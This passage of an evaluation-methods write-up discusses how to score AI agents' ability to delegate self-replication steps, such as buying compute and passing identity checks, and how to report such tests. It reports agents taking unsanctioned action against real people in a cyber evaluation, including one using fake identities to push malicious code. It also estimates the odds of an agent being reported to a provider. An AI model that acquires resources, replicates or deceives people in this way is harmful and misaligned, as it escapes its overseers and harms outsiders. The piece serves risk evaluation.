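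| Vetting | The 2023 agents sometimes used a subagent's wrong results. This appeared in the logs but had no score of its own. |
| Payment | RepliBench tests buying computing power and passing identity checks. This is the skill it covers most directly. |
| Coordination | Three of the 2023 agents could start subagents, and evaluators described their poor briefs without scoring them. |
| Recovery | Changing a failing strategy is part of the 2023 definition. It affects every task, but the tests don't measure it separately. |

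Computing power is also easier to judge than hired work, since a server either runs or doesn't. A system might pass every purchasing task in RepliBench without being able to tell a good provider from a bad one.

An evaluator could fill part of the gap by measuring the losses from delegation on harmless work. In the five-step example, the system retains 60% of the provider's success rate (0.75 × 0.8). The evaluator could measure this kind of figure on translation or bookkeeping jobs with known answers, then apply it to the weak step of a replication test. This is probably the most practical use of a delegation score here, but it assumes that the losses are similar for both kinds of work. They may be larger for replication, since fewer providers would offer the service and the system may not know how to check it.

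### Objections to using the scores as evidence of risk

#### The score describes the market as well as the model

In the table, replacing the best provider with a worse one lowers the success rate from 35% to 24%, even though the system hasn't changed. This is a serious problem when ranking models, and the usual solution is to use a fixed pool of providers. It is less of a problem when estimating risk, because what a system could do in the world also depends on what it can buy.

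Kinniment and colleagues make a similar argument about software. Their results don't set an upper limit on a model's danger, since someone could later retrain it, build a better harness, or write tools that make online services easier for it to use. Growth in the market of capable agents would be another such change, and it could increase the risk from a model released years earlier. The effect is probably small for now, because searches of the public internet have found only a few hundred agent cards, but the score is still worth considering and the test is worth repeating as the market grows.

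#### Providers may refuse, or report the request

People do sometimes stop an agent. In August 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* disclosed that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber evaluation. In the most serious case, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests*, an agent used fake identities to press an open-source maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. The maintainer could see the harmful code and wasn't being paid to provide a service. A company that an agent asks to set up an ordinary server would have much less reason to refuse.

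A refusal does little harm to the system's attempt if it can ask someone else or do the step itself, but a report can end the attempt. In the five-step example, hiring stops being worthwhile if more than 63% of requests lead to a report that ends the attempt, because the step would then succeed less than 20% of the time. Using several providers also raises the chance of being reported. If each of five providers has an independent 10% chance of reporting the system, the chance that at least one does is 41%.

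The objection is therefore a reason to lower the estimate, but not to set it to zero. A tester can include providers that refuse or report a known share of requests, and publish results for several shares. The real shares are unknown and probably depend on how harmful a request looks, so results based on a single assumed share would seem more precise than they are.

#### Payment requires an identity

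Banks and cloud companies often check their customers' identities, which can stop an agent even if it has money. One of the 2023 agents gave up on a hosting company after meeting a security check. RepliBench already includes identity checks among its tasks, so an evaluator can treat them as another step in the chain with its own success rate. Success in a simplified test doesn't show that an agent would pass a real bank's checks.

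How much this barrier matters depends on whether a person deliberately released the agent. An agent acting on its own initiative has no legal identity, so it may be most likely to fail at the identity check, whereas an agent that a person released could use accounts that the person opened. Evaluators should state which situation they assume, because the same delegation score implies different risks in each.

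#### The skill is commercially useful

Nearly everything that helps a system hire a provider for replication also helps it do ordinary work, such as ordering translations for a manufacturer. The AI Security Institute notes more generally that abilities which automate valuable work can also help malicious users. A high delegation score by itself is therefore poor evidence that a model is dangerous, and a developer who trained a model not to delegate well would lose a useful product.

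The delegation score still affects how much a model's failure on another test should reassure an evaluator. A model that can't complete one step alone and is also bad at hiring faces two obstacles to the full sequence. If it hires well, it may need only money to get past the first. Developers also have commercial reasons to improve delegation, so the second obstacle could disappear without anyone working on replication.

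A delegation score shows what a model can do but not what it would choose to do. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* notes that replication attempts in controlled evaluations usually follow specific situational triggers. Evaluators need separate tests of when a model would use its ability to delegate without permission.

### What an evaluator should report

The most useful report gives the system's score alone and its score with providers, side by side. It should also describe the conditions in enough detail for someone to repeat the test:

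| Item | What to state | Entry for the five-step example |
|---|---|---|
| Solo score | Success on the full sequence and on each step, with the number of attempts allowed | 13% overall; four steps at 90%, one at 20%; one attempt each |
| Score with providers | The same figures when the system can hire | 35% overall; weak step at 54% |
| Pool | Number and quality of providers, and how often they refuse or report | Best provider right 90% of the time; all willing |
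| Budget | Money available, including where it came from | Enough for one hire, supplied by the tester |
| Date | Model version, harness, and date of the pool and prices | All fixed on the day of the test |

The report should say whether the system had to earn its budget, since a budget from the tester removes one of the hardest steps. An evaluator who can't test the full sequence should publish the rate for each step and label any combined figure as a calculation.

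The Institute normally runs each task ten times per model, which can be too few to reveal a step that the model completes only occasionally. A model with a 20% chance of completing a step will fail all ten runs in about 11% of such tests, and the evaluator may wrongly conclude that it can't do the step at all. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 13% and 35% on the full sequence, an evaluator needs about 55 runs under each condition.

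Running these tests with live providers would be hard to justify. After its incident, the AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. It resumed most of its evaluation work only after tightening internet access, starting to monitor runs in real time, and reassessing how it designs evaluations (AI Security Institute, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). A test in which an agent tries to acquire resources and approach strangers for help would raise the same concerns, and it would involve outside companies by design.

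That leaves simulated providers, which are less realistic. Uuk and colleagues suggest that for the most dangerous abilities, responsible researchers may never be able to run tests that closely match real conditions. Evaluators can partly compensate by varying the simulated providers' prices, quality and willingness to help. If the system completes the sequence only when every provider is cheap, excellent and willing, delegation adds little to the present risk. If it still does much better than it does alone when half of the providers refuse, evaluators should no longer rely on the weak step to stop it.
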